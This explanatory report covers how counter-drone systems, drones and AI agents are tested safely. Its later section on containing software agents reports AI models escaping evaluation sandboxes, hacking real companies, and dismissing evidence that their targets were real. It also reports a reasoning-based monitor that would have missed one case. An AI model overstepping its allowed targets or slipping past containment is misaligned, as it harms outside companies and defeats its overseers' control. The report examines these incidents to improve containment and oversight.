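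A test script sets the drone's route, height, speed and flight mode. In one example, a drone crosses a border area at a height of 100 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second. In other flights, the drone zigzags, circles, or passes behind buildings and trees. The script also defines a monitored area, where the system must raise an alarm, and a surrounding area, where it may report the drone but should not raise an alarm. Testers can also run periods with no intruder to count false alarms, or use spoofing equipment to create ghost drones.

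To judge the system's reports, testers need the ground truth, a trusted record of where each drone was. Wind pushes drones off their planned routes, so every drone carries the same model of satellite tracker, which testers also use to measure the positions of the sensors. CEN points out that a test can never be more accurate than its ground truth. If the tracker is off by 5 metres, testers cannot tell whether a radar is accurate to 2 metres or 4.

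The clocks in the test equipment also have to agree. If the radar's clock is half a second behind the tracker's, a drone flying at 20 metres per second will appear 10 metres out of place even if the radar is perfect. CEN recommends connecting all the equipment to a local time server, which usually keeps the clocks within a millisecond of each other.

Baseline runs measure the system in near-ideal conditions, such as flat ground with low vegetation and no birds, traffic or buildings. Actual-performance runs measure it at a realistic site. Suppose a system detects a drone at 2 kilometres in the baseline run but at only 700 metres beside a prison. The manufacturer can confirm from the baseline run that the sensor meets its specification, but the second run shows prison staff that they would have 35 seconds' warning instead of 100.

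Ideally, testers run all the detection systems during the same drone flights, so that every system has the same weather. This works for cameras, microphones and radio monitors because they don't transmit. Radars can interfere with each other, so testers run them one at a time and record how the conditions change.

### The metrics

CEN defines 15 metrics. A track is the system's record of one object's movement.

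| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Location accuracy | Distance between a detection and the real drone |
| Range ratio | Nearest and farthest detections, relative to the nearest and farthest distances the drone flew within the area |
| Precision | Share of detections that correspond to a real drone |
| Track completeness | Share of the time that a drone has at least one track |
| Track continuity | Number of separate tracks the system creates for one drone |
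| Track ambiguity | Average number of simultaneous tracks for one drone, while it has any |
| Track spuriousness | Average number of tracks that correspond to no drone |
| Track positional accuracy | Root-mean-square distance between track and drone |
| Track velocity accuracy | Root-mean-square difference between their velocities |
| Longest track segment | Largest share of the time that a single track follows the drone |
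| Tracking immediateness | Delay between the drone entering the area and its first track |
| Probability of detection | Correct alarms divided by the alarms the system should have given |
| Missed alarm rate | Missing alarms divided by the alarms the system should have given |
| False alarm rate | False alarms divided by all alarms given |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and probability of detection |

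(A root mean square gives large errors extra weight.) The tracking metrics show problems that a detection rate does not. If a system loses one drone behind a tree four times and starts a new track each time, completeness may still be 95%, but continuity is 5, and a guard may think five drones are coming.

The false alarm rate needs care, as some invented data show. A trial lasts 600 minutes, with a drone in the area for 60 of them. De Cubber and colleagues measure alarms by duration, so the results might be:

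- correct alarm: 54 minutes
- drone present but no alarm: 6 minutes
- false alarm with no drone present: 18 minutes
- no drone and no alarm: 522 minutes

The probability of detection is 54 ÷ 60 = 90%. By CEN's definition, the false alarm rate is 18 ÷ (18 + 54) = 25%. But the equation De Cubber and colleagues print for the same metric divides by the time without a drone, which gives 18 ÷ (18 + 522) = 3.3%. The contract has to state the formula, because a seller could quote the lower figure and a rival the higher one while citing the same project.

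The prison cannot work out from either figure how many alarms will be false in service, because drones are much rarer there than in a trial. Suppose drones are present for one hour in a 720-hour month. At the same rates, the system gives 0.9 hours of correct alarms and about 24 hours of false ones, so about 96% of the alarm time is false. The number of interruptions also cannot be worked out from duration, since those 24 hours could be one faulty track that lasts a day or 8,640 alarms of ten seconds each.

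After the trial, testers convert each result to a score between 0 and 1, based on what the users want, and may weight the scores before combining them for each function. A buyer should look at the separate scores. A system that scores 0.95 for detection, 0.95 for tracking and 0.2 for identification averages 0.7, but might not be able to tell the smuggler's drone from a parcel drone.

### The COURAGEOUS trials

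The project tested its method in three one-week trials at Athens Airport in March 2023, the Lombardsijde military base in Belgium in October 2023, and the ATLAS test centre in Spain in April 2024. The Belgian trial used the maritime-border scenario. Manufacturers brought their own systems, and the organisers flew both commercial and home-built drones. Some flights followed programmed routes, but police units also flew their own unannounced routes to make the drones' movements less predictable.

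De Cubber and colleagues do not say how many systems took part. They also withhold the performance data, which they consider too sensitive to share because the systems protect critical infrastructure. Many of the companies had agreed to take part only if their results were kept secret. The organisers did not rank the systems either. Their purpose was to evaluate the test method (Borghgraef, Vandewal and De Cubber, 2024, *COURAGEOUS*).

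The published lessons are therefore mostly about how to run a trial. Each system had to report its data in a common format, which the project designed and released openly. CEN also advises testers to overlay the systems' tracks on the drones' recorded routes while everyone is still on site. This can reveal unsynchronized clocks or heights measured from different reference levels.

De Cubber and colleagues conclude that the method can distinguish better systems from worse ones in varied conditions. This is plausible because the trials used real equipment in three countries, but outsiders cannot check it without the data. It would also help to know whether two independent teams testing the same system would get similar scores. The researchers call the restriction to detection, tracking and identification "highly artificial", because customers want a system that also stops the drone.

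### Testing ways to stop a drone

A defeat test needs different measurements, because each method fails in its own way:

| Method | Intended result | What can go wrong | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio jamming | The drone loses its pilot and lands, hovers or flies home | A drone on a programmed route flies on, and other radio users lose their signals | The drone's response, and signal strength outside the site |
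| Satellite spoofing | The drone follows a false position | Other receivers follow it too | Where the drone ends up, and errors in nearby receivers |
| Taking over the control link | The operator lands the drone | The system doesn't know the drone's protocol | Share of drone models it can control, and the time needed |
| Nets and interceptor drones | Capture or collision | A miss, or falling wreckage | Hit rate and landing points |
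| Lasers | Heat disables the drone | The beam continues past the target, or wreckage falls | Time on target, the beam's path and landing points |
| Microwaves | A pulse disables the electronics | Other electronics fail, or the drone falls | Field strength at several distances, and landing points |

Testers cannot simply add these measurements to the European method, because a system that jams or spoofs satellite signals may also corrupt the tracker that supplies the ground truth. To test such a system, they need a separate source of ground truth, such as ground cameras or a radar they have already checked against the tracker.

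Testers also need to compare each defeat with what the drone would have done without the countermeasure. A smuggler's drone that turns back when jammed counts as a success only if it would otherwise have reached the prison yard. Flying the same route with the jammer off shows whether wind or a weak battery would have stopped it anyway.

A system's performance and risks also depend on where it is used. EIN Presswire's *Joint Task Force test advances drone defenses* describes mobile kits that US teams can deploy within 24 hours, with a tracker, a radio countermeasure and an interceptor. A kit that works in a desert may behave differently a day later in a city, where buildings block its view and falling wreckage is more likely to hit someone.

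### Interference with aviation

Counter-drone equipment can also endanger the aircraft it is supposed to protect. In 2018, Congress ordered the FAA to test drone detection and defeat equipment at five airports and ensure that it did not interfere with safe airport operations. The FAA chose Atlantic City, Syracuse, Columbus, Huntsville and Seattle-Tacoma. In earlier trials of detection equipment, the FAA had found more sources of interference at airports than it expected, and operators had needed a lot of time to tell real drones from false alarms.

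Counter-drone equipment needs a separate test for interference with other systems. In March 2025, airline crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received collision warnings about aircraft that were not there. Senator Ted Cruz blamed counter-drone testing by the Navy and the Secret Service, which had used the same radio band as the collision-avoidance system despite an FAA warning. The equipment might have passed any test of its effect on drones, but only a test that included an airliner's collision-avoidance receiver would have revealed the problem.

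The FAA took part in an April 2026 test run by the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, at Joint Base Anacostia-Bolling, across the river from Reagan National Airport. Its involvement was sensible, but the published account includes no measurements of interference.

A useful interference test would record how aviation receivers behave with the equipment off, then on, at each power level and frequency. Radio power in open space falls with the square of distance, so a jammer with 100 times the power needed to disturb a receiver at 500 metres can disturb the same receiver at 5 kilometres. Buildings may protect a receiver on the ground at that distance, but an aircraft on approach has a clear line of sight to the jammer, so testers should place some of the receivers in the air.

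### Scoring side effects

To score the risk from debris, testers can record where each drone or piece of wreckage lands and compare those points with a map of where people would be. Suppose a falling drone hits anyone within an area of one square metre. In CEN's stadium scenario, 50,000 people occupy about 100,000 square metres, or one person for every two square metres, so a drone that falls there would hit 0.5 people on average. If the system stops the drone a few hundred metres earlier, over land with one person per 1,000 square metres, the average is 0.001, about 500 times lower.

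A drone rarely lands directly below the point where the system stops it. If air resistance is ignored, a drone that loses power 100 metres up while flying at 20 metres per second falls for about 4.5 seconds and travels another 90 metres forward. Wind and spinning rotors change this distance, so testers need repeated drops at different heights and speeds. The spread of landing points matters as well as the average, because the few pieces that travel much further than the rest may be the ones that reach a crowd.

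Lost control is harder to reduce to a number. A simple scale would separate these outcomes:

| What the drone did | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Stopped before the fence and came down in a chosen safe area | Success |
| Stopped before the fence but came down elsewhere | Defeat succeeded; score the landing separately |
| Turned back and flew away | Temporary success, since it can return |
| Flew on to its target | Missed activation |
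| Stopped approaching but flew off unpredictably | Defeat failed safely or dangerously, depending on where it went |

Testers should keep watching the drone after the jammer switches off. If it hovers for 30 seconds and then resumes its route, the jammer has only delayed it.

Every trial should include friendly drones, because a system that attacks everything in the air would score very well in a trial with only intruders. CEN includes the case of an authorised drone that strays from its flight plan while still broadcasting its identity. Testers could reproduce this by flying the parcel drone past the prison with a navigation fault. They should also fly it with a broken identity transmitter, because that is when it looks most like an intruder. To show at 95% confidence that the system attacks fewer than one friendly flight in 100, they would need 299 friendly flights without an attack.

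When a person makes the final decision, the trial has to include that person. If a guard sees only a red symbol labelled "drone" and attacks by mistake, the cause may be the display rather than the guard's judgement. Repeating the run with a camera image beside the symbol would help show which it was.

### The lanes at Yuma

In September 2026, Defense Daily reported that the US Army was dedicating "lanes" at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona to counter-drone systems to evaluate them more often. Brigadier General Matt Ross, director of JIATF-401, said that the instruments there give more precise results and help a manufacturer understand why its system is failing. The European black-box method, by contrast, can show that a system lost a drone but not whether the radar, the software or the camera was responsible.

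Permanent lanes also let engineers repeat a test soon after changing a design, but they may end up tuning their systems to Yuma. It is a desert with few trees or tall buildings, so good results there should carry over better to the dry parts of the Mexican border than to a city stadium. Testers can reduce this risk by changing routes and drones without notice and by repeating some runs elsewhere.

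Emery (2026), in *Operation Falcon Peak 26.2 concludes testing at YPG*, reported the end of a counter-drone experiment at the proving ground in September. Blake (2026), in *US Army tests counter-drone tech at Mexican border as cartel drone use rises*, reported that the Army was also testing counter-drone equipment at the Mexican border.

Official accounts can make it hard to judge what a test found. DVIDS's *JIATF 401 Validates Next-Generation Counter-Drone Technology at Yuma* (2026) describes a two-day demonstration of the Sky Valor system in June at the Marine Corps air station in Yuma, not the proving ground. According to the account, Sky Valor, which can stop drones electronically, detected, tracked, identified and defeated them "at extended ranges". The account doesn't give those ranges or the numbers of flights, missed drones and false alarms. An officer said the work had validated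 the system for operational use. Even if the team had managed 12 runs an hour for two eight-hour days without a failure, those 192 runs would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate was at least about 98.5% for the drones and conditions they tried.

### Swarms and drones without a radio link

A swarm can overwhelm a system that does well against a single drone. In April 2025, the UK government announced that its radio-frequency directed-energy weapon, which disrupts a drone's electronics with radio waves, had defeated drone swarms in a trial. In August 2025, the manufacturer Epirus reported that its Leonidas microwave system had disabled a swarm of 49 drones at Camp Atterbury in Indiana. Both results suggest one weapon can stop many drones at once, but one comes from a government developing its weapon and the other from a company selling its own. Because such weapons attack the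 electronics, they should in principle also work against drones that need no radio link, but testers would have to check this separately.

CEN defines a swarm as a group of drones that carry out tasks cooperatively, and proposes testing with at least 20 targets at once. That number is based on manufacturers' claims, and is enough to check the stated limits of at least a quarter of the manufacturers that specify how many drones their systems can track. Tracking 20 drones is much easier than stopping them one by one. An interceptor that needs ten seconds for each drone can stop at most six in 60 seconds, even if it has never missed in tests with one drone at a time. Testers should therefore add drones until the system fails, and record whether the sensors, the operator or the supply of interceptors reached its limit first.

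A cooperative swarm is harder to stop than the same number of independent drones because some can act as decoys while others approach from behind a building. Testers can measure the effect of coordination by flying 20 drones on independent routes and then letting a red team coordinate the same 20.

Drones without a radio link are simpler to test against. Some follow a stored route and others receive commands through an optical fibre, so radio monitors can't detect them and control-link jammers can't stop them. Jamming satellite signals may not stop them either if they navigate by camera. Testers can fly the same drone on the same route with its transmitter on, then with it off, and then without satellite navigation. A system that detects the drone on 19 of 20 flights with the transmitter on, but only 2 of 20 with it off, depends almost entirely on its radio monitor, even if it has other sensors.

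### Comparable results and secrecy

Buyers need results from the same tests on competing systems, but manufacturers and security agencies have reasons to keep those results private. Manufacturers do not want customers and rivals to see their failures, particularly when a product is still experimental. Security agencies worry that smugglers could use published detection ranges to work out how low to fly their drones.

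The agencies' concern is much more justified for some results than for others. It is already public knowledge that a radio monitor cannot detect a drone that transmits no radio signals, so publishing a test that confirms this reveals little. But it would be reckless to publish that the system at a particular prison misses drones approaching from the north below 30 metres.

CEN proposes that EU countries test systems voluntarily and share the data. INTERPOL's *Project Courageous* describes a plan to test a larger set of commercial systems by the same method in the medium to long term. In the United States, JIATF-401 adopted standard evaluation guidelines earlier in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *SkyValor UAS Completes JIATF-401 Counter-Drone Demonstration* (2026). Using shared methods and keeping the results private would let one police force learn from another's trial without informing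 smugglers. This would help stadium owners less, because those without access to the results would still have to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the test method, the types of drone, the number of runs and whether the system met thresholds set in advance, while sharing exact ranges and causes of failure only with vetted buyers. Even a list of passes could help an attacker, who might guess that a system missing from the list for silent drones can be beaten by switching off the drone's transmitter. But an attacker can easily try that anyway, whereas a buyer who doesn't know about the weakness may leave a prison undefended for years.

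Manufacturers are unlikely to accept even limited disclosure while they can sell without it. Large buyers can change that by refusing to consider any system without results from an independent trial. Such a requirement matters more as governments try to move faster, because buyers then have less time to discover what the seller left out. The US tried to speed up counter-drone approvals with a September 2026 memorandum.

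## Keeping the test itself from causing harm

Jamming drones or bringing them down in a trial can hurt people before anyone knows whether the equipment works. Testing a fail-safe carries the same risk. To test the parcel drone's geofence cut-off, engineers have to make the drone stray. If they fly it towards the real motorway and the cut-off fails, they could cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

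Testers can avoid flying a drone at a real boundary by loading a map that puts the boundary across an empty field. But a faulty drone might turn the wrong way or ignore every command, so the range needs protection that works even if the drone and its cut-off both fail.

### Layers of protection on a range

The simplest protection is an exclusion zone, an area that testers keep clear of people. Its size depends on how far a failed vehicle could travel. With 15 minutes of battery and a ground speed of 20 metres per second, a runaway drone could fly 18 kilometres, which is more than many ranges can clear. Limiting the battery charge to three minutes of flight reduces the distance to 3.6 kilometres.

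Flight termination greatly reduces how far a drone can travel past the test boundary. If an observer needs three seconds to notice the crossing and press a button, and the motors stop half a second later, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 70 metres in that time. From a height of 100 metres, it travels about another 90 metres as it falls, so it lands roughly 160 metres past the boundary, before adding a margin for wind.

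The termination equipment needs its own radio and battery. The observer should follow the drone by eye or with a ground camera, because the drone's reported position may be wrong.

The larger zone still matters because termination can fail too. Suppose the cut-off fails on one staged stray in 20 during development, and the termination equipment fails one time in 1,000, the highest rate US launch rules allow for the most critical rockets. One stray in 20,000 would then become a runaway. Over 3,000 strays, spread across several rounds of repairs, the chance of at least one runaway is about 14%. Testers can tolerate that risk if the land out to 3.6 kilometres is nearly empty, but not if it contains a town.

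Designers can also make the equipment stop the motors whenever it loses its own radio signal. This guards against a failed radio, but a brief dropout will destroy a healthy drone. On an empty range the drone is the only loss, so testers can accept far more false activations from the range's safety equipment than they would from a countermeasure in service.

Jamming tests need extra care because radio signals can travel beyond the test site. The jammer may block the termination link, so testers have to check that link with the jammer running before the drone takes off. They can do much of the early work in a shielded chamber or by feeding interference into the receiver through a cable. For outdoor tests, it makes sense for the official permission to set the frequency, power, place and hours. Air traffic controllers also need a direct line to someone who can switch the jammer off.

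Some test vehicles carry a person who can take over. In September 2023, AI flew the X-62A in a dogfight against a human pilot as part of the Air Combat Evolution programme. Gray, a safety pilot on the programme, told The Air Current that the team had left the aircraft's automatic safety trips in place. As a result, every test was "low risk", which in flight testing means no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

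A safety pilot or driver gives weaker protection without such trips, because people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. US accident investigators also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter their complacency.

Testers usually build up from slow, gentle tests to fast, demanding ones, and compare each result with a prediction before going on. With a one-second delay, the parcel drone should stop within 23 metres from a speed of 10 metres per second. If it takes 28 metres, the cause could be a longer delay or weaker braking. At 20 metres per second, the longer delay would add 9 metres to the predicted stopping distance of 73 metres, while the weaker braking would add 19. The testers should identify the cause before they fly faster.

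In dives, crews also plan a time safety margin, the number of seconds between the worst point of a manoeuvre and the point where recovery becomes impossible. The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) added this margin to the US Air Force's guidance. Building up to harder test conditions in steps works less well for software faults, which can appear suddenly at one speed.

These layers can protect people even when the aircraft is lost. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed combat aircraft made by General Atomics, crashed during testing without injuring anyone. AVweb's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, said in a statement to Defense One (2026) that the response validated the Air Force's approach of accepting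 risk in testing instead of in operations.

That trade-off is reasonable when the likely loss is an aircraft, but the people who live near a range have not agreed to it. Losing an aircraft can also create more risk. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a study of a planned flight test, treats missing test data as a safety problem because pilots then have to repeat the flight.

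### Hazard analysis for a jet flown by a neural network

In July 2023, the US Air Force let neural networks fly the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, for the first time. The three-hour flight took place at a complex of offshore ranges in Florida, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force XQ-58A Valkyrie completes AI-powered test flight*. The networks had learned to fly in simulation, and a separate programme had developed the aircraft.

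*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes three layers of protection. The aircraft clipped each of the network's commands to a permitted range and disabled the network if speed or altitude went beyond a limit. The network's own software had been trained to respect the limits and would also disable itself. A remote pilot could disable the network at any time, while another pilot watched from a chase aircraft.

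Bowers, a flight test engineer, and Thomas, a safety researcher at MIT, led a search for gaps in these layers after the usual airworthiness and safety reviews. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for dangerous commands as well as broken parts:

1. Draw every controller, human or machine, with the commands it can give and the information it receives.
2. For each command, ask whether harm could follow from giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time, or applying it for too long or too short a time.
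3. For each harmful case, ask what the controller would have to believe, and what missing or wrong information could lead to that belief.
4. Change the design or the procedures to prevent it.

In one worked example, an uncrewed aircraft low on fuel abandons its landing because it infers a strong crosswind from its sideways drift higher up. The remote operator, who has a report that the ground wind is fine, expects the aircraft to land and orders it down too late. No component has failed, so a review that considered only component failures could miss the accident.

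For the Valkyrie, the analysts assumed that the network could do anything at any time. They found that the limiter checked each command separately, so it would allow dangerous combinations of roll, pull-up and throttle. It also kept no record of earlier commands and could not stop a swing that grew with each correction.

The automatic cut-out was hard to test safely because nobody could easily change its speed and altitude limits, so testers had to fly the aircraft to the real limits. Adjustable limits would have let them set an artificial floor at a safe height and fly through that, just as they can draw the parcel drone's boundary across an empty field.

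The remote pilot's display showed when "autonomy mode" was on, but the network was not always flying the aircraft in that mode. According to MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, confusion about who was in control could have been catastrophic. The analysis also found new risks in a scripted manoeuvre that levelled the aircraft before returning it to the pilot. Flying straight and level is usually safe but could be the wrong choice with another aircraft ahead.

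The team addressed some of the gaps by changing test procedures, an approach Bowers and Thomas call heavy-handed. The team had little choice because the design was already fixed. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the analysis earlier, during design. Their results are good evidence that conventional reviews had missed real gaps, but weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods. The analysis took 11 days of training and work, and another team given 11 more days with a conventional method might also have found some of the gaps.

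The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* claims that the flight "proved out a multi-layer safety framework". But an accident-free flight is a weak test of those layers unless the network did something the layers had to stop.

### Containing a software agent

Testers have to block a software agent's connections, because distance gives no protection. An open connection lets the agent reach a company on another continent in under a second. In the safest arrangement, the sandbox can communicate only with the AI model that runs the agent, and the access keys for that model stay outside the sandbox.

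The test environment should contain only false credentials, such as passwords for dummy accounts. Testers can also plant passwords that trigger an alarm if anyone uses them. They should store logs of the agent's commands and network requests on a separate machine, because an agent that can edit its own logs can hide an escape.

In Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, three Fujitsu researchers treat the sandbox as a whole experiment with eight parts. The same parts describe a physical range:

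| Part | Parcel drone | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Drone and cut-off | Agent and its tools |
| Environment | Empty field with a mapped boundary | Dummy accounts and websites |
| Boundary | Exclusion zone | Blocked connections |
| Inputs that testers control | Routes and injected faults | Tasks and planted instructions |
| Monitoring | Ground cameras | Command and network logs |
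| Intervention | Flight termination | A monitor that ends the run |
| Evidence kept | Flight data and software version | Logs, prompts and settings |
| Remaining risk | Termination fails | An unknown flaw in the sandbox |

Their threat model covers two threats. The system under test can cause harm outside the test, for example through failed isolation or an unsafe link between networks. Someone can also corrupt the test itself by altering the simulated environment or the evidence. A tester who considers only the first threat may contain the agent and still publish a false result.

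Singh and colleagues define 15 dimensions for measuring the evidence from a sandbox, and reviewers also have to check assumptions about matters such as fidelity, coverage and containment. They then apply a weakest-link rule:

strength of a claim ≤ strength of its weakest necessary evidence

For example, a robot arm might pass a large set of simulated tests and then grip a real object dangerously. The simulator may have simplified the gripper, ignored timing delays or left out an object that triggers hidden behaviour. Thousands more simulated passes would not make up for any of these gaps. The rule is a good defence against averaging away such gaps, but reviewers still have to agree on which evidence is necessary. The framework's four worked examples show how to apply it, but not whether it predicts failures in the field.

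Before each run, testers also need to confirm that the isolation holds. They can run a simple program that tries to contact an outside address from every machine the agent might use, including the simulated targets. A failed attempt may only mean that the program is broken, so testers should first check that it succeeds on a machine with an open connection.

That check finds routes out of the sandbox that were left open, but not barriers that a model could break through. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the developer of the Claude models, therefore recommends asking the model itself to try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model should stop and report if it succeeds.

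### Tests that reached real companies

Anthropic made these recommendations after its own isolation failed. In September 2026, it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the testing company Irregular. In each exercise, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target.

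According to their prompts, the models had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, after what Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in released versions, because the exercises were meant to measure what the models could do.

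Meta and Google had similar incidents in exercises run by Irregular. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that an error by the testing partner gave Meta's model unintended internet access. Google's incident happened in May. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), the test's fictional target had the same name as an active business, and someone had left the internet connection open by mistake.

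| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that a company with the fictional target's name was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository while writing that its surroundings were simulated |
| Anthropic research model | Broke into a company's system, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
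| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Broke into one company's system |
| Google's Gemini | Broke into three companies' systems and stopped each time, according to Google |

These failures were rare enough to escape notice. Anthropic initially reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had reached a victim, or about one in 23,500. Before that, it had reviewed only samples of such records, and a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. The initial review also missed some records, and Anthropic did not find the January case involving Opus 4.6 until August.

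In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had been told that everything was simulated. By September, having learned more, it had concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

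Google did not disclose its case until The Wall Street Journal asked about it. The company argued that the model had done no damage and had acted appropriately by stopping. Stopping was better than carrying on, but containment had already failed when the model entered three companies' systems. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, made containment a central issue in a letter to Meta and also questioned how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

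### What the testers changed

Anthropic paused its hacking evaluations and acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now uses a live monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the run and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal tests to more strongly isolated environments. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must verify the isolation before every evaluation and monitor each run.

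Testers should now write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open, the old sentence becomes false and may lead the model to treat a real company as part of the exercise, while the new one still applies. Testers should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because models are more likely to go outside the permitted area when the intended target is offline.

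Anthropic found that a monitor reviewing the model's written reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it would have classified everything as simulated based on that reasoning. Such a monitor can repeat the agent's mistake, much as a geofence cut-off can fail when it uses the same faulty receiver as the navigation system it guards. A rule that blocks every unauthorised connection avoids this weakness because it does not depend on what the agent writes. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its tests.

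According to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Google said that Irregular had changed its testing processes, and Irregular said it had fixed all known issues. Several developers had relied on the same testing company, so one kind of error affected them all. Using several testing companies would reduce that risk, as long as they did not copy each other's set-up.

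In July, OpenAI disclosed a related case in which its models escaped from a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Better configuration would not have prevented this, and a check for open connections beforehand would have found nothing wrong. Only a second barrier, or a monitor able to stop the run, could have contained the escape.

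### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission is considering whether such incidents break the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce their risks. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office's first requests to developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

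Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

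The legal dispute is about an exemption for research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover real-world testing. A developer can argue that it intended only a contained test, and its critics can reply that it still broke into real companies.

The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, said this did not give enough legal certainty. He thinks the law would need updating if the exemption covered escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, argues that the law cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an agent leaves its controlled environment.

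Bloomberg's sources suggest another approach: treating the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. This seems the most useful approach for improving tests, because it focuses on what the developer checked before the run. A developer that had verified and recorded the test's isolation would be in a stronger position than one that had relied on a partner's assurance. But the approach works only if the law applies to internal research.

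### Isolation against realism

Safety measures can change what a test measures. Adding a 400-gram termination unit to a 4-kilogram drone lengthens its braking distance from 30 metres to about 33. Testers can correct for that, but the lack of internet access is harder to correct for, because an agent without it may do its task in an entirely different way. The agent may also realize it is being tested if the sandbox is full of obviously fake accounts.

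Some risk in testing can be worthwhile. Suppose an agent has a fault that harms an outsider in one of every 1,000 tasks, but only when it can use the live internet. Tests in a sealed sandbox would never reveal the fault. A thousand live runs would cause one harm on average and have about a 63% chance of revealing the fault. If nobody found it, a million tasks in service would cause about 1,000 harms.

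This argument supports live tests of an ordinary office agent with all its safeguards on. It is much weaker for hacking exercises, in which testers remove the safeguards and tell the model to attack something. One such run could do more damage than thousands of office tasks, and the outsiders it could harm have not consented. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test without the usual safeguards, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Verifying that the test environment was isolated would not have prevented this, because the testers had chosen not to isolate it.

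Testers can often keep the realistic part of a test and remove the part that does harm. They can copy real websites onto a sealed network, let an agent read a few approved sites but send nothing, or ask a company to lend equipment as a target. They can also add access in stages, as they would raise a drone's speed, opening another connection only after the agent has stayed within its limits at the previous one. Under its rules, Anthropic runs hacking tests in a sealed sandbox by default and allows internet access only case by case, after considering whether testers can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

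A sealed test may not show how a model would treat real systems. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Repeating the test on the open internet would show more about how they treat real systems, but it would put real companies at risk again. A safer next step would be to test them on a sealed copy of a consenting company's network, with clear evidence that the equipment is real and a monitor that blocks any harmful command before it takes effect.

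## What a certificate covers, who grants it and when it lapses

Testing produces logs, failure counts and long discussions of both, but a depot manager deciding whether to fly parcels on Monday will probably read just the certificate. If it states only that the geofence cut-off is safe, the manager cannot tell whether that holds on the route over the town, after last week's software update or against a thief with a spoofing transmitter.

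### A specimen certificate

A useful certificate gives the exact configuration, the conditions and threats that testers considered, the performance they measured, the failures they know about, and the changes that make the certificate void. For the parcel drone, all of this could fit on one page (the details are invented):

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Drone model P4, flight software 6.2, cut-off software 2.1, a separate satellite receiver for the cut-off, boundary map of 1 October |
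| Conditions | Daylight, farmland, within 5 km of the depot, wind below 10 m/s, ground speed up to 15 m/s, boundary at least 60 m from any road or house |
| Threats considered | Navigation faults, lost or frozen satellite signals, and spoofing by an outsider with $3,000 of equipment; attacks by depot staff not considered |
| Missed activations | None in 2,995 randomly chosen strays, so at least 99.9% reliable at 95% confidence |
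| False activations | None in 3,740 normal flights, so fewer than 1 in 1,250 at 95% confidence |
| Stopping distance | At most 47 m past the boundary |
| Forced landings | Expected to hurt someone about once in 1,000 landings (calculated, not measured) |
| Known failures | The height sensor misreads over water; the cut-off does not notice a false position that drifts by less than 0.4 m/s |
| Void after | Any change to the software, receiver, motors, battery or map, until an engineer has assessed it |
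| Suspended after | Any missed activation, or publication of a new attack |
| Expires | After 12 months |

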